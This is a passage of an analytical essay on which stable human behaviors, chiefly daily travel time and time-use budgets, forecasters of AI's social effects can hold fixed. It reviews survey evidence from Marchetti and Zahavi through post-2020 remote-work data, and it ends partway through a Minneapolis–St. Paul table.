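# Which human behavioral constants forecasts of AI's social impact should hold fixed

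## How a forecast uses a stable human behavior

A behavioral constant is a measured feature of human behavior that supposedly stays about the same across societies and technologies. The best-known candidates are roughly an hour of travel a day, about 150 relationships per person (Dunbar's number, after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar) and a more or less steady amount of sleep. Artificial intelligence is making some activities far cheaper or faster, such as drafting a text or finding something to talk to late at night. To predict the social effects, forecasters have to decide what people will keep doing regardless, which is why they want such constants.

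### Holding one quantity fixed

A forecaster holds one quantity fixed and calculates the others from it. Suppose a clerk spends an hour a day answering six letters, at ten minutes each, and an AI system cuts the time per letter to two minutes. A forecaster who assumes the clerk will still answer six letters predicts 12 minutes of work and 48 minutes of free time. A forecaster who assumes the clerk will still spend the hour predicts thirty letters and no free time. Both use the same facts about the technology and the same formula (letters = minutes worked ÷ minutes per letter), but they hold different terms fixed.

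In *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, Marchetti (1994) treated the time people spend traveling as fixed, arguing that basic instincts govern travel more than economic drives do. On that assumption, people use a faster road to travel farther and gain no free time. Marchetti thought this might explain why cost-benefit studies fit travelers' actual behavior so badly.

The same reasoning works for a whole day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (ATUS, 2026) is a yearly US government survey, begun in 2003, of what people did over 24 hours. The second column below shows the average American day in 2025, in minutes. Suppose the average American starts spending one hour of that day with an AI companion, a chatbot used for friendship, emotional support or romance.

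| Activity | Average day, 2025 | Only leisure gives way | Personal care, work and meals stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and other personal care | 588 | 588 | 588 |
| Leisure and sports | 310 | 250 | 278 |
| Work and related activities | 199 | 199 | 199 |
| Household activities | 119 | 119 | 107 |
| Eating and drinking | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Everything else | 151 | 151 | 135 |
| AI companion | 0 | 60 | 60 |
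| Total | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,440 |

In the last column, the hour comes out of leisure, household activities and "everything else" in proportion to their size. Time-use researchers call it displacement when one activity takes time from another because the day cannot grow. Both forecasts add up to 24 hours, so the total gives no reason to prefer either. All the information comes from the rows the forecaster held fixed, and a table with badly chosen rows would also add up to 24 hours.

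*The global human day* (Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) gives a real, large-scale example of displacement, using time-use surveys from 58 countries and employment data from 139. Averaged over the whole population, people in the poorest countries spend more than an hour a day growing and collecting food, while people in the richest spend less than five minutes. From the poorest to the richest countries, this time falls by about 1.2 hours a day, and time spent on meals, media, socializing and recreation rises by about 1.5 hours. Machines saved the time, and people seem to have spent it on leisure. However, the study compares different countries in the years 2000 to 2019 and does not follow any one country as it grew rich.

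### Five meanings of "constant"

People use the word for at least five different things, and they do not bear the same weight in a forecast.

The time a person spends on all activities must add up to 24 hours a day. This is an accounting identity, so no behavior can violate it. As Fajzel and colleagues point out, it also holds for all of humanity, which has about 190 billion hours a day to spend. Forecasters can use it to catch a forecast that does not add up, such as one in which people sleep more, travel more and talk to chatbots more without spending less time on anything else, but it cannot help them choose between two forecasts that do add up.

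Sleep is the usual example of a bodily limit. People who sleep too little for too long stop functioning well, so there is a minimum. But customs and working hours can change how far above that minimum a population sleeps.

Most of the famous constants are only central tendencies, values that population averages cluster around without exactly matching. A population average is the mean over everyone in a group, including people who did none of the activity that day. Fajzel and colleagues estimate that people spend about 1.6 hours a day on meals and 1.1 hours on washing and grooming. They found no detectable trend in either between poor and rich countries, though individual countries fall above and below those values.

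Sometimes the stable quantity is a ratio. Television took half of American leisure time in 2025, 2.6 hours out of 5.2. If that share held, an extra hour of leisure would add half an hour of television, but if the 2.6 hours held, it would add none. A forecaster who confuses the two will be wrong as soon as total leisure changes, though nobody could detect the mistake in a year when the total stays the same.

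Some slow trends look like constants over a short enough period. Americans spent 41 minutes a day socializing and communicating in 2015 and 35 minutes in 2025. The daily figure fell by an average of 36 seconds a year, too little to notice between one annual release and the next. A forecast that runs ten or twenty years ahead should not treat such a series as flat.

### Averages and individuals

In 2025, Americans aged 15 and over worked an average of 3.03 hours a day. This average includes people who did not work that day. On any given day, 39.6 percent of people worked, for an average of 7.65 hours. Employed people averaged 5.02 hours a day, including days off, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* summary for the same year. A claim that working time is stable means little unless it specifies which of these three averages is stable.

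An average can also stay the same while individual behavior changes. If half of a town travels one hour more and the other half one hour less, the town's average does not change. An average can also change while behavior within each age group stays the same. Americans aged 35 to 44 spent 4.83 hours a day on work and related activities in 2025, and those aged 65 to 74 spent 1.14. If aging moved a tenth of the population from the younger group to the older one, the national average would fall by about 22 minutes, even though neither group's behavior had changed.

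A stable average is no evidence that any individual is at a limit. If an activity had a ceiling, individual data should show people clustered just below a certain value, or cutting back in one place whenever they add time in another. An average shows neither pattern. Fajzel and colleagues found that some portions of time were flat across incomes, but they say this does not make them universal, since they "certainly vary among individuals."

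Most time-use surveys can't fill the gap either, because they observe each person for a single day. A respondent who reports no work may be retired or may just have had the day off. Data that follow the same people for years are better suited to the question. *Evidence for a conserved quantity in human mobility* used multi-year location traces of about 40,000 people. The places people frequented changed slowly, but the number of familiar places stayed at around 25 per person. Unlike the hour of daily travel as usually reported, this constant is measured in individuals.

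### How researchers measure daily life, and how they get it wrong

Most of the numbers above come from time diaries, in which people list everything they did over 24 hours. For ATUS, an interviewer telephones one randomly chosen person per household and goes through the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., activity by activity. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. *Testing self-report time-use diaries against objective instruments in real time*, by Gershuny, Harms and colleagues, found that diaries agree closely with camera records. Volunteers from Oxfordshire kept a diary while wearing a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds, which gave 131 pairs of records. Across 31 kinds of activity, the average minutes in the diaries and in the pictures correlated at 0.975. Ordinary questionnaires are much less accurate. In British data, people's answers about how often they exercise implied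 about twice the participation recorded in their own diaries.

The diaries are accurate for averages because individual diarists' mistakes about when activities started and stopped largely cancel out over a sample. Some volunteers' errors were so large that their diaries resembled another participant's camera record more closely than their own.

Overlapping activities are a larger problem. Diaries work best for one thing at a time, and ATUS counts only the main activity, except for childcare. In the Oxfordshire study, people reported 74 minutes of eating where the pictures showed 55, mostly because people talk, read or watch television while they eat, and someone has to decide which activity to count. A person who chats with a companion app while watching a film will probably appear in the statistics as watching a film, and the chatting will seem to have displaced nothing.

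Definitions also distort the data. The ATUS figure for sleep, 9.03 hours, includes naps and sleeplessness. Fajzel and colleagues put time in bed at 9.1 hours worldwide, while wearable devices record about 7.5 hours of sleep among adults. The gap exists partly because diaries count time lying awake and partly because the global figure includes children. The main ATUS table also has no line for travel because the bureau files each trip under its purpose, so the drive to a stadium counts as leisure.

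Nonresponse could also bias the survey's results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey* gives an average response rate of 35.7 percent for 2021 to 2023. A low rate does not by itself prove bias, and the bureau warns in *Household and establishment survey response rates* that the two are not closely related. The results are biased if people who don't respond use their time differently from those who do. The bureau's *Summary of ATUS Nonresponse Bias Studies* (2022) reports that 16 percent of those who declined in an early follow-up study said they were too busy, which is a slight concern for a survey of time use.

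People who keep travel diaries are supposed to record every trip, often for a week, but they forget short ones. Researchers who compared telephone travel diaries with GPS records found that respondents typically left out 20 to 30 percent of their trips and overstated how long the reported ones took. These errors bias estimates of total travel time in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel.

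A change in survey method can be mistaken for a change in behavior. England's National Travel Survey used paper diaries until 2025, when most households switched to a digital one. The Department for Transport's *National Travel Survey 2025* (2026) shows 841 trips per person, down 9 percent from 922 the year before. It compares the survey with the department's separate road traffic statistics, which showed car and taxi traffic rising by 2 percent over the same year. Perera, Crowley and Cornick (2026), in *National Travel Survey 2025*, found no evidence of a genuine decline in travel. Somebody who downloaded the series without the notes would see one of the sharpest drops in its history, in a year when AI use was spreading fast, and could easily attribute the drop to AI.

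ATUS may face a similar break. Its staff made no calls during the federal government shutdown in the fall of 2025, so the survey has no diaries for September 30 to November 11, and the bureau reweighted the remaining days to represent the missing ones. The bureau is also exploring a web version. In a trial of 790 web diaries, respondents recorded longer durations and more unexplained gaps than people interviewed by phone, according to *Evaluating a Web Mode for the American Time Use Survey* by NORC, the research organization that ran the trial.

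Phone records don't rely on people's memory, because the phone logs calls or locations as they happen. But location records omit trips people make without their phones, and call and message logs omit face-to-face conversations.

Surveys that count relationships usually ask people for names, and small changes in the interview can produce large changes in the answers. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks respondents to name the people with whom they have discussed important matters in the past six months (full wording in Healy (2006), *Social Isolation in America*). *Social isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) found that between 1985 and 2004 the average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share of people who named nobody rose from about 10 to about 25 percent.

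The sociologist Claude Fischer replied in 2009 that the drop was probably an artifact, perhaps because the preceding questions had tired respondents. In their *Reply to Fischer*, McPherson and colleagues agreed that the 2004 survey overstated isolation but maintained that networks had shrunk even after adjusting for tired and uncooperative respondents. Paik and Sanchagrin (2013), in *Social Isolation in America: An Artifact*, later traced much of the problem to the interviewers. Lee and Bearman traced it to the election season, when respondents took "important matters" to mean political matters and named fewer people. The critics disagree about the cause, but after a decade of work, the original result no longer supports much on its own.

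### Five tests for a candidate constant

Given all this, a forecaster can put five questions to any supposed constant before building on it.

1. How wide is the range across societies? Whatever the forecaster solves for inherits the width. If clerks in different countries spend anywhere from 30 to 90 minutes a day on letters, the forecast of thirty letters becomes a forecast of 15 to 45. A plus-or-minus figure can mislead here. The 0.2 hours that Fajzel and colleagues attach to their estimate for meals expresses doubt about the world average, and countries may differ by more than that.

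2. Did the quantity hold when technology changed? Stability in quiet decades proves little. The most convincing evidence follows one population before and after a large change, with the same survey method on both sides. Comparisons between rich and poor countries are a substitute, and a weaker one, because such countries differ in much besides their machines.

3. Does a mechanism explain it? Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour*, discusses a talk by the researcher Dokyun Lee on language models that simulate survey respondents, and extends the argument to psychology in general. A model fitted to past observations can reproduce them, and can fill in points between them, without anyone knowing why people act as they do. Predicting a situation unlike any in the data takes an account of causes. A constant with no known cause is a pattern in past data, and AI may well create situations that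 the data do not cover.

4. Could measurement produce it? The English trips and the missing confidants are false changes. False constancy is just as possible, and harder to spot, because a flat line seldom sends anyone looking for errors. A survey that records only main activities could show steady television hours for years while viewers gave more and more of their attention to something else.

5. Does AI act on the mechanism? A constant may have survived cars and telephones because neither touched whatever holds it in place. Suppose that people limit their travel because driving tires them. A faster car leaves that reason alone, and a car that drives itself removes it. Or suppose that people have few close friends because friendship demands time from both sides. An AI companion has no schedule of its own, so half of the constraint disappears, while the user's own hours remain as scarce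 as before.

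## Daily travel time up to 2019

Forecasters relied on a fixed travel time before anyone had measured one. On 3 June 1899, a writer in The Spectator, a London weekly, considered how far from London people could live if a proposed "single-rail" railway were built. The writer held travel time fixed at half an hour and imagined a ring of about fifty miles around the capital, within which people near the line could reach town in that time. Someone with an office in London could then live in the Midlands.

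The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the same observation as a complaint, which the historian of technology Lewis Mumford passed on in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). Russell noted that each improvement in transport enlarges the area over which people have to move. A worker who would have walked half an hour to a job a century earlier still takes half an hour, because faster transport has led the worker to live in a more distant suburb. The remark contains no measurements and concerns only the journey to work.

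### The hour becomes a budget

Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or not TTB, that is the question*, trace the idea of a stable travel time to the British road researcher J. C. Tanner. In 1961 Tanner suggested that people in towns and in the country spend the same total on daily travel, if travel time is converted into money and added to the money spent. His data were poor. Schafer (2000), in *Regularities in Travel Demand*, points out that they left out walking and cycling, and that Tanner worked out travel times from traffic volumes and rough estimates of speed.

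Yacov Zahavi, a transport analyst who did his fieldwork while at the World Bank, turned the idea of a constant daily travel time into a forecasting method in the 1970s. From surveys of cities in the United States and elsewhere, he concluded that urban travelers spend about 1.1 hours a day traveling, and that they spend 3 to 5 percent of their income on travel if their household relies on public transport and 10 to 15 percent if it owns a car. The standard planning models of the time assumed that a household of a given type makes a fixed number of trips, so they could not show better roads leading people to make more trips. Zahavi instead fixed travel time and the share of income spent on travel, and let the number of trips vary. His model calculated how far people would go, how fast and by what means. Zahavi and Antti Talvitie promised that it needed "no lengthy calibration process to observed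 data".

The British transport researcher Phil Goodwin defined a travel time budget in 1981 as an allocation to travel that policy, trends and costs would not influence. A travel time expenditure is just the time people spent. Two cities with the same average travel time have the same expenditure, but that average is a budget only if it would have stayed the same under different roads and prices.

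If the people of a town travel for 70 minutes a day at an average of 30 km/h, they cover 35 km. When new roads raise the average speed to 45 km/h, a forecaster who holds travel time fixed predicts that they will cover 52.5 km a day and save no time. One who holds distance fixed, reasoning that people still have the same jobs and shops to reach, predicts about 47 minutes of travel and 23 minutes of free time.

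Governments usually justify new roads by the minutes they save. If travel time is fixed, people save no time overall, and the road's benefit is the additional places they can reach by travelling 52 km instead of 35. Mokhtarian and Chen do not consider this irrational. Standard models assume that people travel as little as they can while still getting everything done, whereas people with a time budget choose the most attractive set of destinations they can reach within it.

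*The Fast, the Slow, and the Congested*, a study of motor vehicle speeds in over 1,200 large cities in 152 countries, finds that urban travel is roughly 50 percent faster in rich countries than in poor ones. Cities in rich countries have more major roads and cover more land, which raises speeds on uncongested roads, but they are not much less congested. If travel time is fixed, drivers in rich countries should travel about 50 percent farther than drivers in poor ones. The gap in distance among all travelers should be larger, because the speed data leave out people on foot.

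### Marchetti's cities

The physicist Cesare Marchetti, whose 1994 essay made Zahavi's hour famous, applied it to the size of cities. A person who walks at 5 km/h for an hour a day, out and back, can get 2.5 km from home. A circle of that radius covers about 20 square kilometers. Marchetti found that the land around Greek villages averages just over 20 square kilometers, and that no ancient walled city, including Rome and Persepolis, was more than 5 km across. Berlin had a radius of 2.5 km in 1800. With horse trams, electric trams, subways and cars, its radius grew to about 20 km, the distance a person travels in half an hour at 40 km/h.

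Because area grows with the square of the radius, a car that goes eight times as fast as a walker opens up about sixty times the territory. Marchetti followed this a long way. At the density of ancient Rome, a city with an average travel speed of 150 km/h could house a billion people. A magnetically levitated train in an airless tube, accelerating at half the force of gravity for the first half of the trip and braking for the second, would cover Casablanca to Paris in about 20 minutes. A woman in Casablanca could then work in Paris and cook dinner for her children in the evening. (The sum is right, but the train would have to reach roughly 11,000 km/h halfway.)

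The Greek villages are fair evidence because walking speed is well known. Berlin is weaker evidence because Marchetti inferred from the city's 20 km radius that cars average 40 km/h, which already assumes an hour of daily travel. A city can also grow because its population does. Marchetti's other evidence for an instinct includes the claim that prisoners serving life sentences walk for an hour a day despite having nowhere to go, but this probably reflects the prison timetable as much as any instinct.

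People now often use "Marchetti's constant" to mean a half-hour commute each way. Marchetti credited the figure to Zahavi and meant all daily travel, averaged over a whole population and a whole year. In the surveys that Schafer compared, travel for work took only about 13 minutes (0.21 hours) per person per day in industrialized countries, because the average includes children, retired people and days off.

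Marchetti also doubted that telecommunication would replace travel. In French data going back to the nineteenth century, messages and passenger-kilometers had risen together, and he expected that to continue.

### Surveys from 43 countries

Before Marchetti wrote, John Robinson and colleagues had compared diaries kept in twelve countries in 1965 and 1966. Average travel ran from 39 to 90 minutes per person per day, which they called a "remarkably narrow range". Schafer later compiled 26 national surveys from 11 industrialized countries and a few from cities and villages in poorer ones. Villagers in Tanzania and Ghana in the late 1980s, Western Europeans, and Americans in 1995 all traveled for roughly an hour a day, although the distances they covered differed by up to a factor of ten. The mean was 1.09 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

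Some of the spread came from differences between the surveys. In 1985 the British figure was 0.92 hours and the Dutch figure 1.21, a gap of about 17 minutes. Schafer adjusted the British figure because the Dutch survey had left out children under 12, captured more long-distance travel, and used computer-assisted telephone interviews, which catch more forgotten trips. This raised the British figure to 1.15 hours and cut the gap to under 4 minutes. The adjustments are rough, and some spread remained even among the surveys with the best method and fullest coverage, which had a mean of 1.23 hours and a standard deviation of 0.17.

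Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues (2025) published the widest compilation so far in *Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption*. They took time spent on personal travel, such as commuting and shopping trips, from national time-use surveys collected between 2000 and 2019, and estimated paid travel, the work of truck drivers, pilots and sailors, from employment and working-hours statistics. They included 43 of the 58 countries in the global time-use data of Fajzel and colleagues, home to about 4.4 billion people, because only those countries' surveys list travel as a separate activity. Some surveys begin at age 6 and others at 15, so they adjusted the data to a common age range, which made little difference.

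| Average over 43 countries | Mean, hours a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal travel | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| Paid travel | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.27 | 0.21 |

The total is 76 minutes. Morocco had the lowest average, 0.8 hours, and South Korea the highest, 1.8. The universities' press release, AlphaGalileo's *Humanity travels an average of 78 minutes per day*, reported that populations travel for between 66 and 90 minutes, but that range covers one standard deviation either side of the mean. The team found a normal distribution, in which about a third of countries lie outside that range.

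People in richer countries do not spend less time travelling, even though they have faster vehicles and better roads. If travel were only a burden, travel time should shrink as countries get richer, as time spent growing food does. Instead, it rises very slightly with income, though the trend is not statistically significant (P = .179) and income accounts for 4 percent of the variation between countries. Personal and paid travel, taken separately, show no significant trend either (P = .156 and .968).

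A small trend could easily go undetected in a sample of 43 countries, so the lack of a significant one does not prove that there is none. By a rough calculation from the published figures, travel time rises by about 2.6 minutes for each standard deviation of income, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about one minute to a rise of about six. If two countries are two standard deviations apart, the data are therefore consistent with a saving of at most two or three minutes in the richer one, far less than the 23 minutes that a fixed distance would free in the example.

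Those figures compare different countries. For countries with more than one survey, Hunter-Batal and colleagues also found no significant trend over the years (P = .1). They also cite German panel data in which travel time stayed at 1.35 ± 0.03 hours.

### A forecast for any future society

From these results, Hunter-Batal and colleagues draw a very general prediction. "Whatever changes occur," they write, future populations will probably travel for 1.3 hours a day on average, plus or minus 0.2, with a 95 percent range of 0.9 to 1.7. Their purpose is to predict energy use, for which they give a formula:

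energy per day = 1.3 hours × number of people × energy used per person per hour of travel

They argue that this works better than the usual calculation from energy per kilometer, which requires knowing how far people will go. Average distances run from under 10 km per person per day to more than 150 in the European countries and American states they looked at. With the time known to within about 30 percent, the forecaster only has to know how people travel, which varies greatly. An hour of travel takes about 2 megajoules in Pakistan, roughly what cycling uses, and about 140 in the United States and Canada.

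Anyone using the formula still has to forecast speed, because energy per hour is energy per kilometer multiplied by kilometers per hour. They must guess which vehicles people will choose and how fast they will go, so the uncertainty about distance moves into the energy-per-hour term.

Hunter-Batal and colleagues use Germany as their example. Between 1975 and 2005, European cars came to use about 40 percent less energy per kilometer, while the distance each German traveled rose from 25 to 38 km a day. They write that the extra distance more than canceled the energy savings. On those two figures, it canceled most of them, since 60 percent of the energy per kilometer times 152 percent of the distance is 91 percent of the original energy use. Energy use could still have risen if people switched from buses and bicycles to cars, but the example does not include that calculation. The example is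 better evidence about travel time. At 1.35 hours of travel a day, average speed rose by about half, from 19 to 28 km/h, and on these figures people used the whole gain to travel farther.

"Whatever changes occur" is too strong a claim to rest on surveys from 2000 to 2019, which predate the spread of remote work and the drop in travel after 2019. The team also thinks self-driving cars could be an exception, raising the average to 1.6 hours because they tire people less.

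### The case against a constant

Mokhtarian and Chen reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant, except perhaps at the most aggregate level. One of their objections was to Zahavi's choice of denominator. He counted minutes per traveler, meaning a person who made at least one motorized trip during the survey period, and explained that this gave stable results while minutes per person did not. Mokhtarian and Chen wrote that, without a prior reason to prefer travelers, this looks like keeping the results that fit and rejecting the rest.

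Goodwin had already shown that average travel time per traveler depends on the length of the survey. If a population averages 60 minutes of travel per person per day and 70 percent of people travel on any given day, a one-day survey gives 86 minutes per traveler. Over a week, perhaps 95 percent will have traveled at least once, so a week-long survey of the same people gives 63 minutes, about a quarter less, even though their behavior is the same. Among later writers who defended a universal figure, some measured time per traveler and others per person, and their values ranged from 50 minutes to 1.3 hours.

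Daily travel time has also changed over the years in many places. Travel time per person rose between 1970 and 2000 in the region of Kyoto, Osaka and Kobe, where Ryuichi Kitamura and colleagues concluded that the rule "is not constancy, but expansion". It also rose from the 1970s to the 1990s in three of the four largest French metropolitan areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, weekday travel rose from 0.86 hours per person in 1965 to 1.07 in 1981, then fell to 1.03 in 1990. Other series stayed flat, including one for Minneapolis–St. Paul and one for the United States as a whole. Mokhtarian and Chen suspect that national averages look steadier because they combine cities with different trends.

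Not all of these changes are real. Measured travel time in metropolitan Washington grew between 1968 and 1988, but the 1968 survey left out walking and cycling, which may account for the whole increase. Swedes traveled for about 80 minutes a day from 1978 to 1991 but only 69 in 1995. By then the survey had switched from in-person to telephone interviews, and people had also shifted to faster means of travel.

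Averages also hide large differences between groups. One British study found that men with full-time jobs traveled about three times as long as retired women. Janusz Supernak, who published a critique of travel time budgets in 1982, found that employed people traveled longer than people without jobs, and that in Baltimore city residents traveled longer than suburban ones. Individual travel times also vary widely instead of clustering around an hour. In the 1995 American survey, the average was 71 minutes, but half of the population traveled for less than about 50 minutes, and some 7 percent traveled for more than three hours.

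*Seventy Minutes Plus or Minus 10* (Ahmed and Stopher, 2014) reviewed four decades of research for and against a travel time budget. Ahmed and Stopher concluded that the studies could not be compared because they used different data sources, survey techniques and methods of analysis. They recommended following the same people over many days and several years, which most of the studies had not done.

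Hunter-Batal and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that a range from 0.8 to 1.8 hours supports the critics of a strict constant, and they describe their own figure as a central tendency produced by many opposing pressures. A fixed travel-time budget implies that a commuter whose journey shortens by ten minutes will spend those ten minutes on other travel, whereas a central tendency implies nothing about what that commuter will do.

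Evidence from commuters goes against the idea of a fixed travel time budget. Mokhtarian and Chen report a Japanese model by Satoshi Fujii and colleagues in which a commute ten minutes shorter gave people about seven more minutes at home and two more on activities elsewhere, while only 0.36 minutes went back into travel. Average travel time could still stay stable if individuals save time at first and the population loses it again over the years, as people move and cities spread.

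### Why travel time might stay near an hour

Hunter-Batal and colleagues attribute the upper limit to the fact that longer journeys cause more fatigue and frustration and leave less time for everything else. They attribute the lower limit to a wish to get out of the house and explore. In their account, average travel time stays between these limits, while the reasons for particular trips vary between societies.

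If fatigue sets the upper limit, people should travel longer where travel is less tiring. The team points to South Korea, where trains carry a large share of travelers and the average travel time is the highest of the 43 countries, but one country is weak evidence. Robert Kölbl and Dirk Helbing had earlier proposed that people spend a constant amount of bodily energy on travel. This implies that drivers should spend slightly less time driving when congestion makes it more tiring, but Mokhtarian and Chen cite several studies in which congestion and driving time rose together.

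There is some direct evidence that people want to get out. Researchers asked 1,300 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area how long their ideal commute would be, and the answers averaged about 16 minutes rather than zero. But some people value a commute because it separates work from home, so the answers don't show that anyone needs an hour of exploration. The writer in The Spectator, by contrast, predicted in 1899 that once the novelty had worn off, nobody would travel just for the sake of it.

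Mokhtarian and Chen discuss another possibility, that people travel in whatever time is left after sleep, work, meals and other activities, which might be an hour or two. This seems a weak explanation for why travel time is stable, because Americans have more than five hours of leisure a day and could travel much more or much less without changing how long they sleep or work.

In *The Rational Locator* (1994), David Levinson and Ajay Kumar argued that commuting times stay stable because people and firms relocate, an explanation that doesn't require an instinct. When a new road opens, people can live farther out without a longer commute. Some families move there for more space or lower prices, and employers follow the workers to the suburbs. The roads fill up, and the average commute gradually returns toward its old duration. The reverse also happens, as workers whose commute has become unbearable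 can move or change jobs. These adjustments take years, which fits Fujii's finding that a shorter commute at first gives people more time at home.

The relocation argument predicts long trips to work where people can't easily move, and Schafer's data support this. The average trip to work took more than 0.7 hours in the suburbs of Delhi around 1980 and in Singapore in 1991, where poverty or density limited the choice of homes and transport. People there compensated by traveling less for other purposes, one of the few clear cases of a time limit affecting travel. However, Schafer disputes that relocation fully offsets longer distances. In nearly all the countries compared, the average trip to work had become slightly longer in both minutes and kilometers.

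Where people live and work can't explain the whole hour of daily travel, because work travel makes up only about a fifth of it. For shopping and leisure, people seem to choose trips by how long they take. Schafer found that people accept 13 to 20 minutes of travel for a personal errand, whatever the distance, and that American leisure trips grew almost 50 percent longer in kilometers without taking more time. But people in richer populations also make more trips, with more than four a day in the United States in 1995 compared with one or two in the Delhi suburbs.

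Travel time may therefore stay flat across incomes because two large effects cancel. Faster vehicles save time on each kilometer, but richer people go out more often and to places farther away. Goodwin attributed apparent travel time budgets to such offsetting causes. Mokhtarian and Chen add that the stability may disappear if the causes change. A technology that made travel faster without making people richer, or made them richer without giving them more reasons to leave home, could upset a balance that has held for decades. The relocation argument also has a weak point, because it assumes that jobs are done at a fixed place.

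### Is a factor of two too wide?

A forecaster can apply the range to the town whose travel speed rises from 30 to 45 km/h. The table shows the distances under three assumptions about travel time after the change. In the middle row, travel time stays within 10 percent of the town's past average, and in the last row it can fall anywhere in the 95 percent range that Hunter-Batal and colleagues give for a future population.

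| Assumed travel time | Distance at 30 km/h | Distance at 45 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 70 minutes | 35 km | 52.5 km |
| 63 to 77 minutes | 31.5 to 38.5 km | 47 to 58 km |
| 54 to 102 minutes | 27 to 51 km | 40.5 to 76.5 km |

In the last row the two distances overlap, so the worldwide range alone isn't enough to be sure that the people of the town will travel any farther than before. Knowing the town's own daily travel time before the new roads is enough, provided that it stays near that level, as Germany's did. The Dutch average rose from 1.21 to 1.30 hours between 1985 and 1995, about 7 percent, which also fits within the middle row, but the Bay Area's rise of 24 percent in sixteen years does not. A band of 10 percent is reasonable for a forecast of about ten years in a country with good surveys, but too narrow for a longer forecast or a single city.

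The worldwide range makes some forecasts unlikely. If the people of the town still travelled 35 km and kept all the time they saved, they would travel for 47 minutes, slightly less than the people of any of the 43 countries. One of Robinson's averages from the 1960s was 39 minutes, so 47 is possible, but it has hardly any precedent. A forecast that people will keep half the time saved, and travel for 58 minutes, is well within the range. The evidence against it is that travel time is flat across incomes, with no sign that people in rich countries save even five minutes.

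An error of a factor of two in travel time hardly matters for questions where the answers differ by a factor of ten or seventy, such as how much more energy a country of drivers uses than a country of cyclists. Road planners need much more precision. If everyone in a town traveled for 80 minutes a day instead of 70 at the same speed, traffic would rise by a seventh, but the town's travel time would still be very close to the world average.

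## Daily travel time since 2020, and driverless cars

Trains, cars and better roads made travel faster, and people mostly used the speed to go farther. Remote work instead removes a reason to leave home. In 2019, 24 percent of American workers did some or all of their work at home, according to Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026). The share reached 34 percent in 2022 and 35 percent in 2025, so the increase has outlasted the pandemic.

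Suppose a commuter drives 27 minutes each way, five days a week, then starts working from home on two of those days. If travel time is fixed, the commuter will spend the 108 minutes saved each week on other trips, or will eventually move farther from work. A 45-minute drive each way on the three remaining days would restore the old weekly total of 270 minutes. If travel time is only a by-product of the things people do outside the home, the commuter will travel 108 minutes less a week.

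### Three surveys before and after

*Going Nowhere Faster* (Morris, Speroni and Taylor, 2025) compared about 34,000 American Time Use Survey diaries from 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023, covering 12 activities outside the home, 16 inside it, and travel by car, by public transport and on foot. Adults spent about 51 fewer minutes a day on activities outside the home in 2023 than in 2019, and almost 12 fewer minutes traveling, according to the publisher's summary, *Not Going Out is the “New Normal” Post-Covid, Say Experts*. Time out of the home fell from 334 minutes a day in 2019 to about 270 in 2021, then recovered to 281 by 2023, with little change between 2022 and 2023.

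American travel time was already falling before the pandemic. *Going Nowhere Fast*, an earlier study by the same team, found that daily travel time fell steadily from 2003 to 2019, by about 30 seconds a year, while daily time spent on activities outside the home fell by about 1.8 minutes a year. Four more years of that trend would have cut travel by 2 minutes and activities by 7, so about 10 of the 12 minutes of lost travel and 44 of the 51 minutes of lost activities were beyond the trend. The team also found that shorter or fewer commutes could not explain the whole drop in travel.

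People in England spent nearly as much time travelling in 2024 as in 2019. The Department for Transport's *NTS 2024* (2025) draws on the National Travel Survey, in which people of all ages record a week of trips, and gives 370 hours of travel per person in 2019, 353 in 2023 and 362 in 2024. That is about 61 minutes a day in 2019 and a little over 59 in 2024. Distance travelled fell by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, so average speed fell too. People made 7 percent more walking trips in 2024 than in 2019, and the average distance walked was the highest since 2002, which would account for some of the drop in speed.

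The English figure for 2025 is 342 hours, or 56 minutes a day, but it comes from the new digital diary. The Department for Transport warns that people using it record fewer walks of under a mile and fewer car trips, especially for shopping and leisure. Commuting and school trips show no such drop, and the recorded trips seem to have the right length and duration. The average person recorded 81 fewer trips and 20 fewer hours in 2025 than in 2024. That is about 15 minutes per missing trip, compared with about 24 minutes for the average trip, as one would expect if people were forgetting short trips. The 2024 figure is therefore the last that forecasters can compare with earlier years.

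Of the three surveys, England's longer record best supports a constant. Travel time there stayed broadly the same from the early 1970s to 2019, while distance rose until the early 2000s and then fell gradually.

The largest change came in Minneapolis–St. Paul. David Levinson, of the 1994 relocation argument, recovered the region's 1970 travel survey and linked it to later ones for adults aged 18 to 65 in seven counties (*Trends in Twin Cities Travel Behavior, 1970–2023*, 2026). Travel time on days when people worked rose from 70.5 minutes in 1970 to 90.7 in 2019, then fell to 54.4 in 2023. The rise is less certain than the fall because interviewers visited homes in 1970, while the 2019 and 2023 figures come from a newer survey that people answered by smartphone app, website or call center.

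People in the region worked 501 minutes on a working day in 2019, including work at home, and 514 in 2023. Work away from home fell from 390 minutes to 223, while work at home rose from 111 to 291. Levinson concludes that work moved rather than collapsed.

Workers did not spend the saved travel time on going out either. They shopped and did other things outside the home for 64 minutes in 2019 and 60 in 2023. Of the 207 minutes they added at home, 168 came from work away from home, 36 from travel and 3 from outings. People who still drove alone to work in the morning took 21.4 minutes in 2023, down from 27.0, so there is no sign yet of people accepting longer drives in return for making fewer of them. That could still happen, since moving house takes years. The drive times also exclude everyone who had stopped commuting.

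### Did the constant break?

Levinson's data also cover people who had no commute to begin with. The table gives minutes per day. Time away from home means time spent on work, shopping and other activities outside the home, excluding travel. The last two columns show travel time divided by time away from home.

| Adults aged 18 to 65, Minneapolis–St. Paul | Travel, 2019 | Travel, 2023 | Time away from home, 2019 | Time away from home, 2023 | Travel per hour away, 2019 | Travel per hour away, 2023 |
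|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked that day | 90.7 | 54.4 | 453.9 | 282.9 | 12.0 | 11.5 |
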